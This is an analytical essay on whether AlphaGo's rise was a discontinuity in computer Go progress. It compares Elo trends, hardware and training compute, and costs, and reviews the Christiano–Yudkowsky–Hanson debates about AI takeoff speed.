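In September 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will improve, discussed how large a jump AlphaGo had been. Christiano started from Grace's rate of one stone a year and put the programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 dan. He read DeepMind's results as showing that AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger about four years later, with one of those stones coming from more computation during play. He thought this put AlphaGo Fan within one or two stones of the best humans, and that beating them soon afterwards was therefore not a big discontinuity.

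However, AlphaGo Fan was a prototype still improving rapidly, so Christiano thought the later programs gave a better measure. He estimated that the best of them was about eight stones stronger, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of these stones to computing power and suggested that the program was perhaps six years early. Because he thought DeepMind's rating method exaggerated the margin a little, he was willing to accept about five years.

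Yudkowsky distrusted measuring strength in handicap stones. He suspected that someone had looked back for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable, and he called Elo the obvious choice. He also doubted that any program could be eight stones better than AlphaGo. He would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him a nine-stone handicap.

Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed amount of Elo, and he repeated the calculation in Elo. He estimated that programs had previously improved by 200 points a year and that the best AlphaGo program was 3,200 points stronger than the programs of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so it came 11 years early. He subtracted at least two years for hardware used during play and some more for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine. He then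 revised his overall best guess to about ten years, so the six-year figure understates his final view.

The deduction for hardware may be too large. AlphaGo Zero used far less hardware during play than the AlphaGo Fan cluster. The earlier trend also included regular hardware improvements, so the deduction should cover only computing power beyond that growth.

Yudkowsky also said that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. *A graphical representation* equates a 9-dan professional with a 9-dan amateur, which is only four ranks above 5-dan amateur. The leap would be about 11 ranks if each professional grade were a full rank above the last. Professional grades are much closer together than that because only players already near the top of human strength qualify, and nine grades divide that narrow range.

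Yudkowsky asked whether the professional grades were also close together in Elo. They are, but less so than in stones. At a third of a stone per grade and Labelle's 302 Elo points per stone, a professional grade is worth about 100 points, compared with 150 to 230 for an amateur rank. The leap from strong amateur to champion was therefore bigger in Elo than in stones, but much smaller than one would expect from the titles.

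### Ratings among close relatives

DeepMind's ratings for the later programs depend mostly on games between versions of AlphaGo, which can exaggerate differences in strength. Two versions with similar networks tend to choose the same moves and misjudge the same positions. If one searches a little deeper or evaluates a little better, it finds most of what the other finds and more, and it may win nearly every game. Against an unrelated opponent, mistakes that both versions share decide more of the games, so the improvement produces fewer wins. The exaggeration accumulates when each new version's rating is based on the previous one's.

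DeepMind's tests of the first AlphaGo give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Removing a component lowered its rating by only 40% to 78% as much in handicap games against Crazy Stone and Zen as in the overall ratings. If AlphaGo Zero's 2,041-point lead over AlphaGo Fan shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 800 to 1,600 points. At 150 points a year, AlphaGo Zero would be 8 to 13 years early instead of 16.

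Games against people provide an estimate that does not use these ratings at all:

- At 187 to 302 Elo points per stone, the four-stone gap between the older programs and a top professional is 750 to 1,200 points.
- Tencent's Fine Art, which had probably reached about the level of AlphaGo Master by January 2018, was then 650 to 800 points stronger than the professionals it played.

Together these make a program of Master's strength about 1,400 to 2,000 points stronger than the older programs. The difference is 2,929 points in DeepMind's ratings. By the estimate from human games, Master arrived 4.5 to 8.5 years earlier than a trend of 150 points a year would predict. Master was a little over six ranks above the older programs, and by that measure it was only about a year and a half early.

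Of the two estimates, the one in Elo better shows how reliably the new programs beat the old ones. It assumes that Fine Art and Master were roughly comparable, but avoids the larger problem of rating a family of programs mainly by their games with one another. Zero was stronger than Master, but nobody measured the difference in games against people.

### The ten-year threshold

AI Impacts calls an advance a moderate discontinuity if it exceeds ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one if it exceeds 100 years. AlphaGo Fan falls short of ten years when measured against any earlier trend except the standstill after 2012. If DeepMind's ratings are taken at face value, AlphaGo Zero passes ten years as long as earlier programs were gaining less than 209 Elo points a year. It passes 100 years only if they were gaining less than 31 points a year, or about one rank every five years,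 which is far slower than programs improved from 1991 to 2012.

Whether AlphaGo Zero's total counts is also uncertain, because AI Impacts compares each new record with the one immediately before it. DeepMind set several records in two years. At 150 points a year, these are the separate jumps:

| New record | Previous record | Elo gain | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 6-dan programs, March 2012 | 1,211 | 4.5 |
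| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | AlphaGo Fan | 595 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 6.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 327 | 1.4 |

None of these jumps reaches ten years. The AlphaGo programs amount to a moderate discontinuity only if they are counted as one event and the earlier trend is taken from the slower estimates. Even then, the discontinuity would not clearly be robust, because earlier progress had been irregular. According to Grace, the record in the Taiwanese contests fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year. If the trend was one stone a year, that result was three years ahead of it, a larger jump than AlphaGo Fan's when measured in ranks. But the prizes came in two-stone steps, which made progress look more sudden than it was.

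AI Impacts has not published a calculation of this kind for Go, though its collection of cases includes chess and image recognition. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system. AI Impacts says it has not investigated the claim, and questions whether anyone had previously put effort into that goal.

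Chess progressed more evenly than Go, with no departure from trend as large as AlphaGo's rise over two years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds one notable jump, in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate. That jump was partly due to hardware, because some programs on the rating list moved to faster computers just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace notes that the average program on the list gained 120 points from the change, and that chess programs normally improved by about 50 points a year. More than two of the four years may therefore have come from the faster computers.

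AlphaGo's departure from the earlier trend is modest over the whole history of computer Go. Grace estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, counting from 1987, by which time they had already passed beginner level. That date depends on guesses about early programs, and an earlier one would lengthen the estimate. Without AlphaGo, programs improving by one stone a year from 6 dan in October 2015 would have matched top professionals around the end of 2019.

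### Comparing programs on equal hardware

AI Impacts' *Research topic* outlines a method for the hardware-adjusted study of Go that the group wanted. A researcher would measure how much individual programs gain from extra hardware, then estimate how much of the long-term improvement hardware explains. The group guessed that this would take about 100 hours and said Grace's 2013 survey had already done part of the work. *Promising research projects* makes the request more generally, for any one field of AI.

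The closest published study appears to be *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). From 104 observations of Go programs, it finds that strength rose by 84 Elo points a year, that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more points, and that computing power explains 49% of the variation in strength. The 49% figure is close to Grace's estimate of about half, but it does not show that hardware caused half the progress. Software and hardware improved over the same years, so some of the gain attributed to one may come from the other. The study also does not isolate the jump to AlphaGo.

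A more direct test would play old programs against new ones. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes using such matches in chess to measure both how little computation a new program needs to beat an old one on the old one's hardware, and how much computation the old program needs to compete with the new one on modern hardware. The two results can differ greatly because programmers design each program for the machines of its time.

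DeepMind's tests partly answer the first question for Go, but a fair comparison that excludes hardware gains from AlphaGo's results must also exclude them from the earlier trend. If half of the 150 points a year came from hardware, better software added only 75. The table gives both comparisons, with negative numbers for a program that arrived later than the trend predicted.

| AlphaGo's hardware | Elo above Crazy Stone | Years early, whole trend | Years early, software's half of the trend |
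|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 252 | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| 2 GPUs | 809 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 8 GPUs | 961 | 2.8 | 9.2 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison on equal hardware, but its figures change by more than seven years when one GPU is added. The hardware was also not equal, since all three machines had 48 CPUs and Crazy Stone had 32. DeepMind's data is therefore not enough to determine how much AlphaGo improved on earlier software running on the same hardware.

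At Grace's rate of 100 Elo points per doubling of computation, Crazy Stone would have needed roughly 12 doublings, or about 4,400 times as much computation, to make up its 1,211-point deficit against the AlphaGo cluster. That would have taken about 24 years if processor power doubled every two years. At the 60 points that MoGo gained from its last measured doubling, Crazy Stone would have needed about 20 doublings, or more than a million times as much computation, which would have taken about 40 years. Both estimates may be too low, because each further doubling tends to add less and extra rollouts do not correct the older programs' errors in capturing races.

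## Concentrated investment or algorithmic breakthrough

The AlphaGo programs came a few years ahead of the earlier trend. DeepMind had new ideas, but it also put more people and computing power into Go than anyone had before. Go programmers credited both from the start. When Huang announced the win over Fan Hui on the computer-Go mailing list, one reply praised both the value network and the "surprising power of the cloud."

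### People, computation and money

Before AlphaGo, a strong Go program was usually the work of one or two people. Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, Ojima and Kato developed Zen, and Tian and Zhu built darkforest with some engineering help. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage (2016) put AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20 people, taking the lower number from a remark by David Silver and the higher one from the *Nature* paper's author list. Brundage thought the effort was closer to IBM's work on Deep Blue or its quiz-show program Watson than to other computer Go projects.

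Rebuilding AlphaGo today takes much less effort than creating the original did. According to *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang rebuilt it as one of his projects during a sabbatical of a few months. But he could draw on ten years of published methods, so his project is weak evidence of how many people the first version needed.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* measures the computation used in training in petaflop/s-days. One unit is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 0.006 units. AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much, or 1,860 units according to Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). That is 24 times the 79 units used by Google's translation system, the largest of the other projects for which OpenAI shows its calculation.

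OpenAI aims to be right within a factor of two or three, and its estimate can be checked against DeepMind's published numbers. Zero's 40-day run produced 29 million games. At 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, the network evaluated about 9.3 trillion positions. With 79 layers of 256 filters, each evaluation takes about 34 billion operations, so the games took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. This is twice OpenAI's figure but within its margin of error. Adjusting the network's weights took about 7 more petaflop/s-days, so nearly all the computation went into playing games.

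GPU time gives a rougher estimate for the first AlphaGo. DeepMind trained its three networks for about 1,450 GPU-days and may have needed another 350 to generate the value network's games. OpenAI rates the GPUs of those years at 5 to 10 trillion operations a second and usually assumes a training run achieves a third of that speed. On these assumptions, the total is 3 to 6 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero used roughly 300 to 600 times as much. DeepMind published too little about AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master for a similar estimate.

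The number of games is a misleading measure of this growth. Including self-play, the first AlphaGo used about 31 million games, slightly more than Zero. Carey writes that it needed about ten times fewer than Zero, but counts only the 160,000 human games. The first AlphaGo's self-play games took little compute because the networks chose each move without a search, whereas Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move.

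Estimates of what AlphaGo Zero cost differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buying the hardware, according to Hassabis | Up to $35 million |
| Final run at Google's public cloud prices | $35 million |
| Final run at Google's own costs | About $3 million |
| Whole experiment, based on cloud prices | $3–10 million |
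| Whole experiment, based on the hardware's price | $10–30 million |

All but the first are Carey's estimates, and his overall guess is $10 million. The two $35 million figures match only by chance. One is the price of machines that DeepMind also used for other projects, and the other is the cost of renting chips at $6.50 an hour each, enough for about 5,600 chips for 40 days. Carey assumes that Google's own costs were a tenth of the rental price. If DeepMind's machines lasted three years, using them for 40 days would cost about $1.3 million before electricity, so his $3 million is plausible.

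OpenAI thought that even the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth less than $10 million. This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's figure unless much of DeepMind's hardware served other projects. By any of these estimates, the program cost more than a hobbyist could afford but little for Google, which spent $16.6 billion on research and development in 2017.

### What changed from version to version

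The Elo gains in this table come from DeepMind's tournaments, which probably exaggerate the later ones.

| Step | Elo gain | Main new ideas | Chips during play | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan | 1,211 | Policy and value networks guide the search | From 32 CPUs to 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | About 3 to 6 petaflop/s-days |
| Fan to Lee | 595 | Value network learns from games played with search | From 176 GPUs to 48 TPUs | Longer, with larger networks |
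| Lee to Master | 1,119 | Policy network learns from the search; one deeper, shared network | From 48 TPUs to 4 | Amount unpublished |
| Master to Zero | 327 | No human games, rollouts or hand-designed features | 4 TPUs for both | 1,860 petaflop/s-days |

The hardware used during play could explain part of the first step but none of the later ones, because DeepMind went from 176 GPUs to four TPUs between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero while the rating rose by 2,041 points. Training computation is a better candidate. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, ten times as much training computation added about 500 points. At that rate, 300 to 600 times as much would add about 1,250 to 1,400 points, or 60 to 70% of that gain.

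However, Jones's programs learned from their own searches, as Zero did. AlphaGo Fan's policy network learned from a fixed collection of human games, and more training on such games helped little. Facebook trained its move predictor for much longer than the two weeks it needed to perform well, but it ended up about as accurate as DeepMind's. The training loop that DeepMind introduced with Master made extra computation much more valuable. OpenAI attributes the growth of training runs mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once, as self-play allows, and being willing to pay for them.

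### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

On 28 February 2016, between AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, Brundage argued that a strong result does not show how much the algorithms have improved until one adjusts for hardware, data and effort. He also proposed tracking more than one state of the art, such as what a small team could do with modest hardware (Crazy Stone) and what more than a dozen of the best AI researchers could do with a huge cluster (AlphaGo). Comparing the two programs directly confuses better methods with greater resources.

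His case about hardware rested on DeepMind's tests. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and extra hardware alone took it from amateur to professional level. He extrapolated from the relationship between GPUs and rating to estimate that AlphaGo would reach about 3,500 points with five minutes of thinking per move, which he took to be roughly Lee Sedol's level. The estimate is reasonable. Going from two seconds to five minutes doubles the thinking time 7.2 times. The cluster gained 56 points per doubling of its GPUs, so at the same rate its rating would rise from 3,140 to about 3,545. But this assumes that the gains would not shrink, and DeepMind improved the networks instead of relying on those gains.

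Adjusting for data turned out to matter least. Brundage thought much of AlphaGo's strength might have come from its collection of KGS games, but the Edinburgh and Facebook teams also trained on KGS games, and AlphaGo Zero needed no human games.

DeepMind's effort is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Brundage pointed to the team's expertise as well as its size. Silver and Huang had worked on computer Go for years, and their knowledge guided the choice of networks and the order of training. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply applied DQN, its existing program for learning Atari games, to Go. AlphaZero came closer to that standard in December 2017, when the same method also learned chess and shogi, but DeepMind had developed it through two years of further work on Go.

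Brundage said in advance that a win over Lee, success through self-play alone, or superhuman play in other games would raise his opinion of these techniques, and all three happened within two years.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a few simple ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky had reached a different conclusion on the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. He wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend and refuted the idea that new algorithms never cause sudden jumps. But the decade figure was based on experts' expectations. Measured against Go programs' earlier progress, AlphaGo Fan was about two to five years early.

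In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) returned to a 2008 dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky calls "foom". Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect that AI would depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, so no single laboratory could get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero looked to Yudkowsky like a counterexample. It became stronger after discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and DeepMind had built it without a market of specialised suppliers. Programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in two years, without any AI improving its own design.

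DeepMind kept removing parts from its Go program while the program's rating rose, which supports Yudkowsky on simplicity. Human knowledge still had some value, because Go-specific inputs and training targets later cut KataGo's training time by a factor of about 2.6. The computation used for training also grew, even though DeepMind's program became simpler.

He was less accurate about DeepMind's lead. He wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason had to be Google's specialized TPU chips, DeepMind's expertise in using existing ideas, or both. Facebook built a similar program within about six months of the paper, using ordinary GPUs instead of TPUs. The final version needed 2,000 GPUs, so cost was still a barrier for smaller teams.

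Hanson accepted that a simple design can matter a great deal for a particular tool. Computer scientists already had general tools that far outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool. But he expected systems with abilities as broad as the whole economy to need complicated combinations of many tools, so finding one more tool would not put its inventor ahead of everyone else. On this view, sudden progress in a game is unsurprising and has little bearing on broad systems.

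One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero replaced a complicated combination of parts, which is some evidence that the need for complexity can shrink. AlphaZero strengthens this objection because one method worked for three games. But DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, and all three have exact rules and a clear result.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that large, lumpy innovations with a big effect on a system's performance could change his mind. AlphaGo's networks and training loop fit that description within Go. They do not settle his dispute with Yudkowsky, which is about whether a broad program could improve abruptly, since both agree that a narrow one can.

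### Christiano on a neglected game

In a September 2021 discussion he published with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano said DeepMind could make so much progress because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". When a lot of money depends on a technology, many teams look for improvements and tend to find the easy ones early. In a neglected field, easy improvements can remain undiscovered until someone spends enough to look for them. Christiano added that even the first AlphaGo had taken much more engineering than any earlier Go program, so he was not surprised that a prototype won.

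The first step in the ledger fits this account, but it also fits a breakthrough, because DeepMind's ideas and its spending arrived together. Darkforest shows that access to a rich company's hardware was not enough. Facebook assigned about two people to it, and they did not build a value network. Darkforest's result is still compatible with Christiano's view, since Facebook had not made an effort comparable to DeepMind's.

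Chess had attracted more work than Go, and its programs improved more smoothly. But chess programmers could already score unfinished positions well, so no single missing idea could have helped them as much as the value network helped in Go. The years after 2016 are a somewhat better test because Tencent, Facebook and others were investing in Go too. The largest lead on record between rival programs fell from AlphaGo Fan's 1,211 Elo points over Crazy Stone to about 700 for Facebook's program over Leela Zero in 2018. Christiano would predict this, although the newcomers were also copying published methods, which would have narrowed the gaps anyway.

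In a conversation earlier that month (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo broke the trend despite containing very little new technology. He argued that a program with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95% of the final program's ability, so people can always find precursors afterwards, even if those precursors gave no warning.

DeepMind's tests partly contradict this for Go, because AlphaGo without any one of its three main parts was still stronger than the old programs, though weaker than the complete version. The public saw no program of intermediate strength because darkforest, the nearest equivalent, was much weaker and DeepMind kept its own prototypes private.

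Yudkowsky suspected that people choose their measures in hindsight, and not only for Go. He told Christiano that someone could surely draw a graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual, for example by plotting destruction per unit of an entire industry's spending. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress is the same.

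The charge does not apply to Grace's trend, which predates AlphaGo, and Christiano pointed out that his own graph dated from 2014. To support his claim that AlphaGo came as a surprise, Yudkowsky recalled superforecasters giving it a 20% chance against Lee, but the combined forecast on Good Judgment Open was 65% the day before the match.

In a published conversation with Christiano in November 2021, Yudkowsky challenged the economic argument by pointing to EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games with far less practice than earlier ones. DeepMind had already invested heavily in that problem, so he thought the result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view that large jumps happen only where few people are trying.

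### Money without the value network

Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, describes how ideas and hardware can substitute for each other. As researchers learn more, they need less computing power to reach a given ability, while the power available to them grows. They reach the ability when the available power matches the amount they need. He was writing about general AI, but the same reasoning applies to Go, and DeepMind's tests show roughly how much hardware each idea could replace.

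Without the value network, DeepMind would have needed many more GPUs to reach the same strength. Removing the network weakened the program by 190 to 474 points, depending on the opponents. At 56 points per doubling of GPUs, making up the smaller loss would have taken about ten times as many GPUs as AlphaGo's cluster had, or some 1,800, which Google could have afforded. Making up the larger loss would have taken about 350 times as many, or more than 60,000. Both figures are probably too low, because extra GPUs were already adding less and less.

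A program without a value network might therefore still have beaten Fan Hui, but probably not Lee Sedol five months later. To reach AlphaGo Lee's rating through hardware alone, it would have needed to double its number of GPUs at least 14 times, an increase of more than 16,000-fold. DeepMind could have spent the money in other ways, such as training the policy network on moves chosen by a search with rollouts. It published no such experiment, so a slower route to superhuman play can't be ruled out.

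The task is much harder without the policy network as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts a challenge from Yudkowsky to play Go at professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only the technology of 2006. Sixteen times the CPUs in AlphaGo's cluster would be about 600 times as many as Crazy Stone used, or 9.2 doublings. At a generous 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would reach about 2,850, just short of Fan Hui's 2,908. At the 60 points MoGo gained from its last measured doubling, it would reach only about 2,480. Crazy Stone also used improvements made after 2006, so the challenge probably couldn't have been met.

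### AlphaGo's ideas on 2005 hardware

Brundage thought that the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program 10 or 20 years earlier. If processor power doubled every two years, a chip from 2005 was about 32 times slower than one from 2015. A 2005 cluster with as many chips as AlphaGo's would have equalled about 38 CPUs and five or six GPUs from 2015. This is close to the hardware of the single-machine version in DeepMind's tests, which was rated only slightly below Fan Hui.

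Training would have been the bigger obstacle. The first AlphaGo took roughly 1,800 GPU-days to train, or 36 days on 50 GPUs. On chips 32 times slower, that would have been more than three years. This estimate assumes that researchers could easily use GPUs for neural networks, and OpenAI notes that such use was uncommon before 2012. If ordinary processors were another ten times slower, training on 50 of them would have taken about 30 years.

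A rich sponsor could have shortened the computation by buying more machines, so a program as strong as Fan Hui was perhaps possible in 2005, at enormous cost. AlphaGo Zero was not realistic then, because TPUs did not yet exist and its 40-day run would have taken three and a half years on the same number of chips at 1/32 of the speed.

Brundage also considered the opposite case, in which DeepMind started 10 or 20 years later with the same ideas. Cheap hardware might then have let its first program jump straight from amateur to superhuman level. A field can therefore make a large jump without unusual spending if it neglects a workable method while computers improve.

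A direct experiment could test how far modern hardware compensates for old ideas. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a proposal from AI Impacts to give students a 1970s or 1980s understanding of neural networks and see how well they do with modern computers. The equivalent for Go would be to limit a well-funded team to methods no newer than Monte Carlo tree search.

### A jump in public or inside DeepMind

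Issawiki also includes questions about whether Go strength jumped within DeepMind, how many designs the team tried, and how good the second-best design was. If DeepMind built and discarded many prototypes, its internal progress could have been gradual even though outsiders saw a few large jumps. The answers matter for the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, but much less for Hanson's argument, which allows for jumps in narrow tasks.

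Infrequent publication can make steady progress look like a series of jumps. From October 2015 to October 2017, the best AlphaGo rating rose by 2,041 points, an average of 85 a month, compared with an earlier trend of about 12 a month. If DeepMind had released a new version every month, each with the average gain, outsiders would have seen progress at about seven times the old rate, but no single jump worth more than about seven months of earlier progress.

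The real gains may have been less even, and DeepMind's tests suggest how large the biggest ones could have been. Adding the finished value network to the rest of the first AlphaGo was worth one to three years of progress at the earlier rate of 150 points a year, and adding the policy network was worth three to five. Residual networks and the shared network later added about four years each. The first working version of each idea was presumably weaker than the one DeepMind measured, so its researchers probably saw smaller steps.

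Only a few details of the unsuccessful attempts are public. DeepMind's first value network memorised human games, and the team's early attempts to learn entirely from self-play were unstable. Both problems had specific solutions, and strength may have risen quickly once the team found them. Hassabis also remarked that AlphaGo was stronger than the team had perhaps expected. Dated ratings of the prototypes would show whether that strength came from a sudden gain or months of smaller ones, but DeepMind has not published any.
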